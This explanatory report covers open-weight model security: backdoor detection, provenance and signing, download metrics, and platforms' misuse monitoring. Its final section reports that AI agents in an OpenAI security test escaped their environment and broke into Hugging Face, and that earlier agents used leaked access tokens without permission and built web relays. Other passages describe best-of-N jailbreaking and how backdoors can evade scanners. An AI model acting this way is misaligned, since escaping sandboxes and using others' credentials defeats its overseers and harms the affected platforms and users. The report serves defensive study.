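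Small add-ons called LoRA adapters, which change a model's behaviour without replacing all its weights, may be easier to check. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that correctly classified every adapter in a test covering three families of models with 2 to 3 billion weights. The detector first has to learn from examples of clean and poisoned adapters for the same original model.

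Pallakonda and colleagues compared weights differently, by measuring how far each model had moved from the original. The backdoored agent moved 2.2 times as far as its harmless twin in the smaller model and about 1.5 times as far in the larger one. They think model hubs could run this check, which seems optimistic because the platform would need to train the harmless twin itself, using the uploader's method and the harmless part of the uploader's data. Few developers publish their data in that much detail, and someone hiding a backdoor has a strong reason to lie about it.

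### What checking millions of models would take

The checks that don't need the trigger differ greatly in the resources they require. The table shows what a platform would need before starting and what it would have to do for each new model. The sample size of 500 adapters for the work of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues comes from Khilar.

| Check | Needed in advance | Work for each new model |
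|---|---|---|
| Turning up the randomness (Pallakonda and colleagues) | A way to recognise a harmful tool call | About 10,000 answers |
| Recovering the trigger (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | A scoring rule for each kind of harm | 510 samples, then tests of likely triggers |
| Imitating activations (Haselhorst and colleagues) | A trusted, related model and a broad set of prompts | One training run on roughly 10,000 prompts |
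| Reading the trigger from weights (Khilar) | The original and about six clean models trained from it | Calculations on the weights |
| Classifying adapters (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | About 500 sample adapters for each original, 100 of them poisoned | Calculations on the weights |
| Training a harmless twin (Pallakonda and colleagues) | The uploader's method and harmless data | One full training run |

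The two checks that only involve calculations take little computing once the preparation is done, and the preparation would be worthwhile for an original model with thousands of derivatives. The other checks require running or training every model. If such a check took one hour on one machine, checking Hugging Face's 3.2 million models would take one machine about 365 years, but checking the 45,000 most popular repositories, which account for nearly all downloads, would take 50 machines a little over five weeks.

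Checking popular models therefore looks practical, at least for small ones. Most downloaded language models have fewer than 10 billion weights, which is within the range researchers have tested. It is less clear whether checking the largest models is practical. The DeepSeek model described earlier has 763 billion weights, more than 50 times as many as the largest model on which Bullwinkel and colleagues tried their scanner.

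Reviewing a scanner's alarms could cost a platform more than running the scanner. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) built a scanner that combines several kinds of evidence and tested it on 22 models. It labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored", and labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". A platform could act on the "backdoored" label, but the "suspicious" label would be useless because every clean model got it too.

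An alarm may also be correct even if nobody sabotaged the model. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop trigger-like weaknesses by accident, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. A platform might reasonably warn users about such a weakness, but it shouldn't accuse the uploader of planting it.

### Uncensored models are easier to spot

Uncensored models are easier to identify, even when their names don't label them as uncensored, because the change shows in their ordinary answers. A platform could send the derivative a few hundred requests that the original model refuses and count how many it answers. The platform would need the original model, or a record of its refusals, and a way to grade the answers. It wouldn't need to find a trigger, because an uncensored model answers such requests every time.

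This test would show that someone had weakened the model's refusals, but not whether its answers were accurate enough to help a criminal or why the uploader had changed it. It would also miss a model that drops its safeguards only when the prompt contains a trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues tested two models that refused harmful requests unless the prompt ended with a particular string. Both would look properly safeguarded to a platform that didn't know the string.

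### What a clean result means

A clean result shows that one check, at one level of effort, found no sign of the kinds of backdoor it can detect. How reassuring that is depends on who might have planted one. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor that produces a fixed phrase. If Microsoft's scanner kept catching 36 out of 41 of these, about one in 8,200 of the models that passed would still have one, which is a worthwhile improvement. But if the attacker had prepared for the scanner and it caught almost nothing, a pass would barely change the risk.

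Better scanners may not close this gap completely. Khilar cites proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can give some kinds of network a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights will find. Those proofs assume that the attacker sets the weights directly. Khilar also cites work arguing that backdoors installed through ordinary training can in principle be recovered, so the proofs don't make it pointless to look for them.

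A clean result also applies only to the weights that the platform tested. Pallakonda and colleagues warn that whoever compresses a model could add a backdoor in the process. Even if DeepSeek's own files passed, the compressed copy that drew more than ten times as many downloads could still contain a backdoor.

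## Can records show who made a model and what it was built from?

A user who picks ISTA-DASLab's compressed copy over DeepSeek's own files might want to know who runs that account and whether the copy really came from DeepSeek's weights. Provenance is evidence of who made a model, what it was built from and whether anyone has altered it. A digital signature can establish who released a file, but signatures have been rare on Hugging Face. The platform mostly relies on uploaders to say what a model was built from, and they often don't.

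### Who vouches for each record

The most basic record is the account name. Anyone can open an account under an unused name, as the person behind the fake privacy filter did. Hugging Face marks some organisations as verified, which means that it vouches for the name but not for everyone who works there. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) points out that any member with permission to edit can change any of the organisation's models.

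Uploaders supply most of the other records themselves. A model card is the description on a model's page, which should explain what the model is for, how its makers trained it and where it fails. It can include a base-model tag, which names the model this one was built from. Hugging Face uses these tags to link models into families, but an uploader can leave the tag blank or name the wrong model.

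The uploader also chooses the licence, which sets the legal terms of use. According to *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025), 61.5% of models on Hugging Face have a standard open-source licence, and 12.1% have a licence that forbids particular uses.

An AI bill of materials lists who made a model and what it was built from, in a format that software can read. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes two ways to make one. A program can collect the facts from the model's page, so the list is only as reliable as the uploader. Alternatively, a program can record the data and settings during training and sign the result, which is much stronger evidence but requires the developer's cooperation from the start.

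### How signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF, has published a standard for signing models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) and *Sentry* (2025) describe the standard and Sigstore, the signing system it builds on. The process has four steps:

1. **Hash the files.** A program computes a hash of every file in the model and puts the hashes in a list. Changing even one weight changes the hash.
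2. **Sign the list.** The publisher uses a private key to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, but only the holder of the private key can make it.
3. **Publish the identity.** The publisher can simply announce its public key. Alternatively, it can log in to Sigstore with an existing account, and Sigstore ties the signature to that login and records both in a public log.
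4. **Verify on download.** The user's software hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the list, and checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected publisher.

The identity check is essential because a matching hash shows only that the file is the one on the list. As *Caleta* (2026) notes, the value of a match depends on how the user got the list. An attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and its hash.

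A valid signature proves that the files haven't changed since the holder of the key signed them. This would help against someone who stole a developer's access token, because the thief couldn't sign an altered model without the key. The signature doesn't show that the model is safe, that the signer is honest or that the model card is true. The person behind the fake privacy filter could have signed it, though not as OpenAI.

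DeepSeek could sign its weights and ISTA-DASLab could sign its compressed copy, but neither signature would show that the copy was made faithfully from DeepSeek's weights. To check that, someone would have to compress the original weights again in the same way and see whether the files matched. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked at 198 of the most downloaded repositories of GGUF files and found that none recorded enough detail to repeat the compression. Only 19 stated which version of the compression software the publisher had used.

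Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight compressed files from one publisher and matched only one using the information in the model cards. When they added a compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model, they matched seven exactly. Publishers could easily record both details. Even an exact match wouldn't mean the model is safe, because the original weights might already contain a backdoor.

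Few people seem to sign models, and even fewer seem to check the signatures. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* found that 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories (0.21%) had changes signed with an older method, which signs each edit. In early 2024, according to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), Hugging Face displayed whether such a signature was valid but didn't publish users' keys, so outsiders couldn't easily check for themselves. Adoption has probably grown since these studies. Nvidia, for example, now signs the models in its own catalogue with the OpenSSF standard, but customers have to set up the check on download themselves. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) analysed 1,156 program files that used models with known security problems and found no recurring pattern of developers verifying where a model came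 from.

### How much is missing

*Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) cites a 2025 analysis of 63,000 Hugging Face models, in which 30.2% had a documented base model. Some of the others were not derived from another model, so the share among derivatives must be higher. In a survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 40.0% of those who publish models and 45.3% of those who use them named undocumented base models as an obstacle to tracing ancestry. For their study of downloads, Longpre and colleagues had to pay annotators to record the ancestry of the most popular models by hand. Records of training data are also patchy. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) started with 152,246 models that had at least one like or were ancestors of such models. They could link only 39,942 of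 these, or 26%, to a training dataset, even when they counted datasets listed for a model's ancestors.

Estimates conflict on how many models have a card. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found one for 67% of 1.86 million models, while *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) says that more than 60% have none. The first figure seems more reliable, because Laufer and colleagues requested the card for every public model and *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* got a similar result. But a card may contain little information. A derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and around 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

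Bills of materials made from these pages have the same gaps. Erfan and colleagues generated one for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The bills averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness. This overstates how complete they are, because 20 of the 100 points are for basic fields that the program fills in for every model. They averaged 19.5% on the part that covers the model card. About 73% listed a licence and 39% listed training datasets.

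Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models and found that 15% of derivatives had a different licence from their parent, usually with looser terms. Google's licence for its Gemma models bans some uses, including sexually explicit content, and requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass on the terms. Gemma derivatives that change licence most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such bans. Someone who finds the derivative first would not know that the restrictions existed.

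Many licence changes break the parent model's terms. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) traced how licences change from one model to the next and classed 34.8% of the distinct sequences as incompatible. The most common conflict was a non-commercial licence becoming a commercial one. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that developers also dropped restrictive terms in 35.5% of the steps from model to application.

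### Working out a model's ancestry

When the tag is missing, the parent's name may appear elsewhere. The settings file of a chatbot called rockchatbot, which Ajibode and colleagues reproduce, still lists Microsoft's DialoGPT-small as the model it was loaded from. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested how much the text of model cards helps in ranking possible parents for about 2,000 derivatives whose tags had been removed. A method would score 1 if it always ranked the true parent first, and 0.5 if it always ranked it second. A method based on links between models scored 0.55, and first searching the card for a parent's name raised this to 0.83. The benefit in practice is probably smaller, because uploaders who never filled in the tag may also be less likely to name the parent in the card.

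An uploader who wants to hide a model's origin can delete all of this, but the model's behaviour is harder to disguise. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently gets wrong in a way that unrelated models rarely do. If a suspect model makes the same unusual mistakes, it is probably related to the original. In 770 comparisons, the test found 87.8% of related pairs and wrongly matched 1% of unrelated ones. It needs the original's numerical scores for each possible answer, but only ordinary text replies from the suspect. It also assumes that nobody has trained the suspect to evade it.

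Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, tried an earlier test that also compares outputs. It missed 14 of 160 related pairs and wrongly matched only one of 2,400 unrelated ones. Neither test shows which of two related models came first, so Li and colleagues developed a method for that. It needs the weights of both models, A and B, and of a third model from the same family, W. Treating each set of weights as a point in space, it calculates

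overlap(A) = cosine of the angle between (B − A) and (W − A)

and then does the same from B. Suppose A is the parent of the other two. Separate training runs tend to change the weights in unrelated directions, so the angle at A is close to 90 degrees and the overlap is near 0. From B, however, both A and W lie in roughly the same direction, because B has to undo its own training to get to either of them. If the two training runs made unrelated changes of equal size, overlap(B) is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The model with the lower overlap is therefore probably the parent.

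This method picked the right parent in 95.3% of decisions across 176 language models, and the evaluation took about eight hours on one graphics processor. It can fail if B and W were trained in similar ways, because their changes then point in similar directions. Li and colleagues treated uploaders' declarations as the correct answers, so they couldn't count any false declarations as errors.

Other methods limit the risk of false accusations, which matters if a platform might penalise someone. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents one that returns a short list of likely relatives. In a test with two true relatives among 50 candidates, the list included both 96% of the time and had 2.1 models on average. The method in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on later training examples leaving stronger traces than earlier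 ones. It can work from text alone, but it needs the original developer's record of the training order.

### Finding every derivative of a flawed model

Nguyen and colleagues used base-model tags to find 24 derivatives of distilbert-student, a model that classifies the sentiment of text and has had more than 655,000 downloads. Scanners had flagged the original because its pickle file could run harmful code. The derivatives had 11,925 downloads in total. Four had switched to safetensors, but others still used pickle, and most had never been scanned. The warning appeared only on the original model's page, so someone who downloaded a derivative might never see it.

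The same pattern held across the 16,977 flagged models in the study. The researchers used tags to find 419 derivatives of these models, 43 of which had their own warnings. The real number is unknown because the researchers could trace only derivatives whose uploaders had declared a parent model.

Suppose a base model with a newly discovered backdoor has 1,000 derivatives. People made 600 directly from it, 300 from those 600, and 100 from those 300. To find them, the platform starts at the base model and follows the tags down. Each tag lists only a model's immediate parent, so if a model's tag is missing, the platform misses that model and everything made from it. The table shows how many derivatives the platform would find if tags were missing at random.

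| Derivatives with a correct tag | Found among the first 600 | Found among the next 300 | Found among the last 100 | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 540 | 243 | 73 | 856 |
| 70% | 420 | 147 | 34 | 601 |
| 50% | 300 | 75 | 13 | 388 |
| 30% | 180 | 27 | 3 | 210 |

With 70% tagged, the platform could warn the owners of about 600 models and would miss about 400. Real families can be more fragile. Laufer and colleagues describe an IBM model with 146 declared derivatives over five generations. Only 18 came directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 descend from two of those, so one missing tag could hide dozens of models. A flaw in a popular Qwen model would be a much bigger problem, since Lambert and Brand found that 69% of new derivatives in February 2026 were based on Qwen.

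The platform could test untagged models for ancestry. If Zhang and colleagues' test worked as well as it did in their study, it would find about 350 of the missing 400. But among 100,000 untagged models, a 1% false positive rate would also produce about 1,000 false matches, roughly three for every real one. The earlier test that Li and colleagues tried would produce only about 40 at its measured rate, though that rate is based on a single error. These results are good enough for a notice saying that a model may descend from a flawed one and that its owner should check, but not for automatic removal. Even some true derivatives won't have the flaw, because their makers may have changed the file format or trained the flaw away.

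The easiest improvement would be to show a model's warning on every model that uploaders have tagged as its derivative, as well as on the original. This needs no new test, and it would make the tags immediately useful for safety.

### Signing without a real name

The main objection to stricter records is that they would burden people who publish anonymously or in their spare time. These people matter to open AI. Longpre and colleagues found that users with no affiliation accounted for 38.7% of all downloads since 2020, and 33.8% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. If a platform demanded identity documents, some publishers would stop, including some with good reasons to stay anonymous.

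But signing doesn't require a legal name. The OpenSSF standard accepts a plain key, so a contributor can sign under a pseudonym, and users can check that version 2 comes from whoever made version 1. Logging in to Sigstore is less private because Sigstore records the login in a public log. However, an attacker caught using a pseudonym can create another key in seconds, and users can't tell from a new key whether its owner is trustworthy.

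Signing could also be optional, which would spare small contributors but might leave most models unsigned. Signing is optional on GitHub, and *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found valid signatures on only 9.65% of the changes that users uploaded themselves. A reasonable compromise would be to keep signing optional for most people but require proof of identity from any account that presents itself as a known company. That would make impersonation harder without adding requirements for hobbyists who publish under their own pseudonyms.

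## What can platforms see of how models are used, and what would watching cost in privacy?

A signature or a list of ancestors describes a model before anyone uses it, so a platform can't use either to tell whether the person running an uncensored model is a novelist or a blackmailer. That depends on the prompts and outputs, which repositories never see. Inference platforms do see them, but some companies that run open-weight models delete them as soon as they have answered the customer, and many customers want it that way. Serious misuse often becomes visible only across many requests, and a platform that has deleted them can't go back and check.

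### What each platform can observe

The table shows what each kind of platform could observe if it chose to look, which may be more than it keeps. Tool calls are the commands an agent writes to use its tools.

| | Model repository | Inference platform | Router | Plain cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Uploaders, and downloaders who log in | Customers, or only the router they came through | Customers | Customers |
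| Payment | Paid plans only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model files | Yes | Yes | No | Not ordinarily |
| Downloads | Yes | None, since users don't receive the weights | None | Only the amount of data moved |
| Prompts and outputs | No | Yes | Yes | Not ordinarily |
| Tool calls | No | Yes, as the model writes them | Yes, as the model writes them | Not ordinarily |
| Computing load | No | Yes | Only the amount of text | Yes |

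Once a user downloads a model, the repository's operators can't see what happens to it unless someone uploads a derivative.

Even an inference platform can't see everything. An agent's tools usually run on the customer's computers, so the platform sees the command the model writes and whatever result the customer's software sends back, but not what else happened on the machine. If the request came through a router, the platform may know only the router's account, and would then need the router's help to connect a suspicious prompt to a customer.

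Repositories can record more about downloads than the public figures show. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a log that large customers can buy, covering every request for their own models and datasets. Each entry gives the time, the repository, the country and region, the software that made the request, and a hash of the user's ID, or of the internet address if the user wasn't logged in. In *Analytics for model downloads*, an undated thread on the company's forum, James asked who was using a model and was told that Hugging Face didn't log which user downloaded which model, for privacy reasons. The hashed IDs suggest that it can now link downloads to accounts, at least for customers who buy the log. After an attack like the fake privacy filter, the platform could use that link to warn everyone who had downloaded the files while logged in.

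### Why download counts mislead

Hugging Face's download figures count requests for certain files, not completed downloads. According to its *Models Download Stats* page as of October 2024, the default file is a small one that holds the model's settings. A request counts even if it only retrieves details about the file, such as whether it has changed. If a company had 50 servers that each checked for an update once a day, they would add 1,500 downloads a month without ever transferring the weights, while a large deployment that runs from its own copy might add just one.

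File format also affects download counts. Hugging Face counts every file downloaded from a GGUF repository, so someone who copies a repository with twelve compressed versions of a model adds twelve downloads. In *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, yjernite warns researchers that Hugging Face counts downloads differently for repositories that package models in unusual ways. Comparisons between an original and its compressed copies, such as the one between DeepSeek's files and ISTA-DASLab's, are therefore rough.

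Other sources of noise that yjernite lists include copies stored on the user's machine, rented machines whose internet addresses keep changing, and downloads that the platform later removes as spam. Spam removal might explain why some models' all-time totals fell from one day to the next, as a user reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*.

Download counts are also easy to inflate on purpose. The fake privacy filter's 244,000 downloads in 18 hours average fewer than four requests a second, which one ordinary computer could send. Outsiders saw only the total, but Hugging Face could have checked whether the requests came from a few addresses or from the same software. An attacker with thousands of hijacked computers could disguise that, however.

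Downloads and hosted use can also give quite different rankings. Lambert and Brand report that Qwen models had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026, more than twice as many as models from the next eight major developers combined. But on OpenRouter a month earlier, models from DeepSeek and the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi accounted for 58% of the text that leading open models processed. Much of this difference probably arises because people download Qwen's many small models to run themselves and pay inference platforms to run large ones. Lambert and Brand still find that the measures agree on broad trends, but a safety team that chose which models to examine by downloads alone might neglect some of the models that hosted agents use most.

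### How inference platforms look for abuse

The simplest check is a filter on each prompt and output. A classifier, usually a smaller model trained to recognise certain kinds of harm, scores the text, and the platform blocks it or raises an alarm if the score is too high. The platform can do this while handling the request, so it doesn't need to store anything.

This kind of filter misses harm that builds up over several requests. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks about the weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A security consultant might ask either question, but the combination may point to an attack.

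Repeated attempts to get past the filter leave a similar trail. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps submitting the same request with small changes, often hundreds of times, until the model answers. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of working, 300 variations would give the attacker about a 95% chance of at least one success. Someone looking at the whole series would immediately recognise the attempt, but a filter that judges each prompt separately ignores the similar ones before it.

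In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it had previously deleted immediately. Automated systems search the stored text for patterns. By default no employee can read it, but a small group of approved reviewers can if, for example, the systems flag something. Every access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

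Human review also starts an investigation. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators work out what a user was doing and, where they can, who the user is, and then ban the accounts. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used AI to write malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

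Anthropic's later cases show how much investigators can learn from a long series of requests. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operators' AI agents checked whether security products detected their malware and rewrote it until none did. A single request to revise the malware might pass for ordinary debugging. In another case, criminals stole a company's API key, a secret string that gives access to a paid AI service, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account belonged to a legitimate customer, so its name and payment details would have looked normal.

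OpenAI found a dating scam in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a network probably based in Cambodia used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to Indonesian men, and to produce business reports that estimated how much each victim could pay. In isolated cases, users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it based this estimate largely on the scammers' own messages and couldn't confirm how much they claimed to earn.

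These reports are good evidence that companies can find serious misuse when they keep records, but much weaker evidence about how often misuse goes unnoticed. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or novel, and neither company can count the operations it missed.

### What hosts of open-weight models keep

Companies that run other developers' open-weight models often keep far less. Together AI, for example, gives new organisations zero data retention by default, so it doesn't store their prompts or outputs. It does keep account and billing information, along with the time of each request, the model used and the amount of text processed.

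With those records, Together AI might notice that an account was suddenly sending a hundred times as many requests, which could mean that someone had stolen its key. But it couldn't reconstruct the Russian operation or the dating scam, because requests to rewrite malware can look the same in a billing record as requests to rewrite a shopping website. Zero retention still allows a host to filter prompts as they pass through, but Together AI's description of the arrangement doesn't mention any filter or any search for patterns of misuse.

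DigitalOcean, a cloud company, runs some open-weight models itself and passes requests for other models to their developers. It doesn't normally store prompts or outputs. But for batch jobs, in which a customer submits many prompts together, it can keep policy-breaking material for up to a year as evidence for law enforcement, which implies that it checks some batch jobs.

DigitalOcean also offers an optional service called Signals, which records an agent's prompts, tool calls and intermediate steps and labels possible problems for the customer. A customer could use this to notice its own agent misbehaving. But DigitalOcean promises not to combine one customer's records with another's, so DigitalOcean couldn't use Signals to find an attacker working through several accounts.

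Meta, which develops the open-weight Llama models, reserves a broader right to monitor use. Its *Llama API Data Commitments* allows the company to use prompts and outputs from its own hosted service to check that customers follow its acceptable use policy.

The rules can differ even within one company's catalogue. As of November 2026, a DigitalOcean customer who chose Claude Fable 5.2 had to let Anthropic retain their data for 30 days, while one who chose an open-weight model on DigitalOcean's own machines did not. Someone who wanted to hide what they were doing could therefore choose the open-weight model.

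Competition makes this difficult to change. Only Anthropic develops Claude, so customers who want its best model have to accept its terms or negotiate. But many companies host the same DeepSeek or Qwen model, so a host that started keeping prompts could lose customers to one that didn't. Even Anthropic wrote in a risk report, according to Axios, that its policy posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow.

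### When a user spreads requests over several providers

Keeping records doesn't help much if each company sees only part of a user's activity. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly finding malicious users who seemed to rely on several models. One influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators.

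OpenAI's 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. OpenAI learned what happened next only because the same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The status reports also described the use of AI models on the organisation's own machines, where no outside provider could monitor them.

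Suppose an attacker needs 60 suspicious requests to break into a company, and each provider investigates any account that makes 20 in a day. If the attacker sends 15 requests to each of four providers, none of them investigates. A router that handled all 60 could detect the pattern, but only if it kept records and checked them.

Providers could close some of this gap by sharing alerts. Anthropic already shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners in some cases. An alert that let another provider recognise the same attacker might contain the following:

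- **The activity:** for example, hiding remote-access software from antivirus programs, with the dates.
- **Technical traces:** hashes of the malware and the addresses of the servers it contacts.
- **A way to match the user:** such as a hash of an email address, payment card or internet address.
- **The strength of the evidence:** whether a person has confirmed the finding, and when the alert expires.

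None of this requires sharing prompts, but matching users still reduces their privacy. There are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 internet addresses, so a computer can hash them all and find the one that matches a given hash. Mixing a secret key into the hash would keep outsiders from doing this, but not the providers that hold the key. Technical traces reveal less about the user, but a provider that retains no requests could check them only against new ones.

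Shared alerts would also spread mistakes. If four providers automatically banned anyone one of them flagged, a single error could cut off an innocent customer from all four. It would be safer to treat another company's alert as a reason to review an account than as proof of misuse.

### The case for privacy, and what monitoring can do without

Prompts can contain sensitive material, which is a strong reason not to keep them. A bank may send customers' financial records, a law firm privileged documents, and a hospital medical notes. Many of these organisations must follow rules on who may see such material. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 after Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, also declined to run its verified tests on the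 model because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

Stored data can also be put to other uses. In 2025, the court in The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero retention because it had never kept their data. Similarly, a hacker who broke into a host's systems could steal only the data the host had stored.

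Data protection law also limits monitoring. DigitalOcean describes its Signals customers as "controllers", who decide why and how to process personal data, and itself as a "processor", which acts on their instructions. Under European law, a processor generally can't reuse the data for its own purposes. A host that wanted to search all its customers' prompts for attackers would therefore need a legal basis as well as the technical means.

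Supporters of monitoring can reply that a company doesn't need to keep everything forever or have staff read it all. Thirty days of records would have covered the whole period when criminals used the stolen API key. OpenAI and Anthropic have both designed systems in which software looks for patterns across requests while the customer controls the stored text.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system called Private Safety Processing. Either the customer stores the prompts and outputs, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys the customer holds. Automated systems look for misuse across related requests. If they find any, OpenAI receives only the category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and can share the text to appeal. OpenAI does keep images flagged as possible child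 sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report such material.

Anthropic's equivalent stores the data in the customer's own cloud account. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials, and send any alarm directly to the customer. The customer's staff review the alarm, and no Anthropic employee needs to see the text.

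If someone has stolen a bank's key, or one of the bank's agents is misbehaving, the bank is the right organisation to tell. If the customer is the attacker, an alarm that goes only to the customer achieves nothing. Customer-only alarms may be acceptable for large, established companies, but they would be a poor way to monitor anonymous customers of an open-weight model. OpenAI's approach handles a malicious customer better because OpenAI gets enough information to suspend the account. But a category and a severity wouldn't let a second provider recognise the same attacker, so this privacy protection also makes sharing alerts harder.

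Both systems still require software to read the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that "our employees can't see it" is a weaker promise than "our systems can't see it". When the two companies announced their plans, neither had published an independent audit or the exact criteria for raising an alarm. Customers would have to trust that the software looked only for serious misuse and that the companies wouldn't quietly broaden the definition of serious misuse.

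### When safety filters refused the victim

Monitoring can also harm people whose requests only look malicious. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team wanted AI models to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading commercial models through their developers' online services. The analysis required sending large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests.

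The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Using AI agents, the team finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, including the stolen credentials mentioned in it, inside the company. Hugging Face recommends that other organisations choose and test such a model before they need one.

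This is only one case, and Hugging Face doesn't say how many requests the filters blocked or how much time it lost. It also had the staff and chips to run a large model, which a hospital or small business might not. Still, the incident shows a harm from false alarms that a count of wrongly blocked requests would not include. A legitimate user who can't get help from a monitored service may move to an unmonitored one, where the original provider can no longer see what they do.

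Hugging Face says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, argues in *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* that the underlying problem was that the provider couldn't verify that the logs came from Hugging Face's own systems, or that its security team was making the requests. OpenMined suggests that the requests could have included verifiable evidence of both, so that the provider could make a narrow exception.

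That seems sensible, but attackers would also benefit from an exception for victims. The intruders had already stolen several of Hugging Face's credentials, so a provider that accepted an ordinary login as proof might have helped them. A company would do better to register its incident responders with a provider in advance, using credentials it keeps outside the systems an intruder is likely to reach.

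## What happened when AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal security test escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They got in on a Saturday and spent about two and a half days inside before Hugging Face's security team shut them out. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and analysed the intruders' logs with GLM-5.2, but couldn't tell whose agents they were. OpenAI didn't realise that the agents were its own until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

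### Leaked tokens and a web relay in May

OpenAI agents had used Hugging Face without permission two months earlier. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an agent in a training run on 13 May couldn't find a file it needed. It searched Hugging Face using someone else's access token, which was already exposed on the internet.

On 26 May other agents found six more exposed tokens. In just over an hour they wrote a file to a user's repository, asked the platform to create a private dataset, and built a Space that acted as a relay, fetching web pages for them. They first used the relay to run a Google search for a file they were missing. They then requested access to two restricted collections of test questions and set up a second relay from another user's account.

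All of this happened on Hugging Face's service, so the platform could observe the tokens, the new repository, the relays' code and the access requests. None of these would have looked alarming alone, because people create private datasets and small web applications every day, and a valid token makes a stranger look like the account's owner. The combination was more unusual, because several people's tokens came into use within a short time, probably from the same network. OpenAI doesn't mention any reaction from Hugging Face. It says it has no evidence linking this activity to the July attack, which came from a different research project.

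### Why the agents went after Hugging Face

The July attack grew out of a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, which proves that the attack worked. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full hacking ability, so it turned off the filters that normally block hacking. Some of the tasks seem to be impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model.

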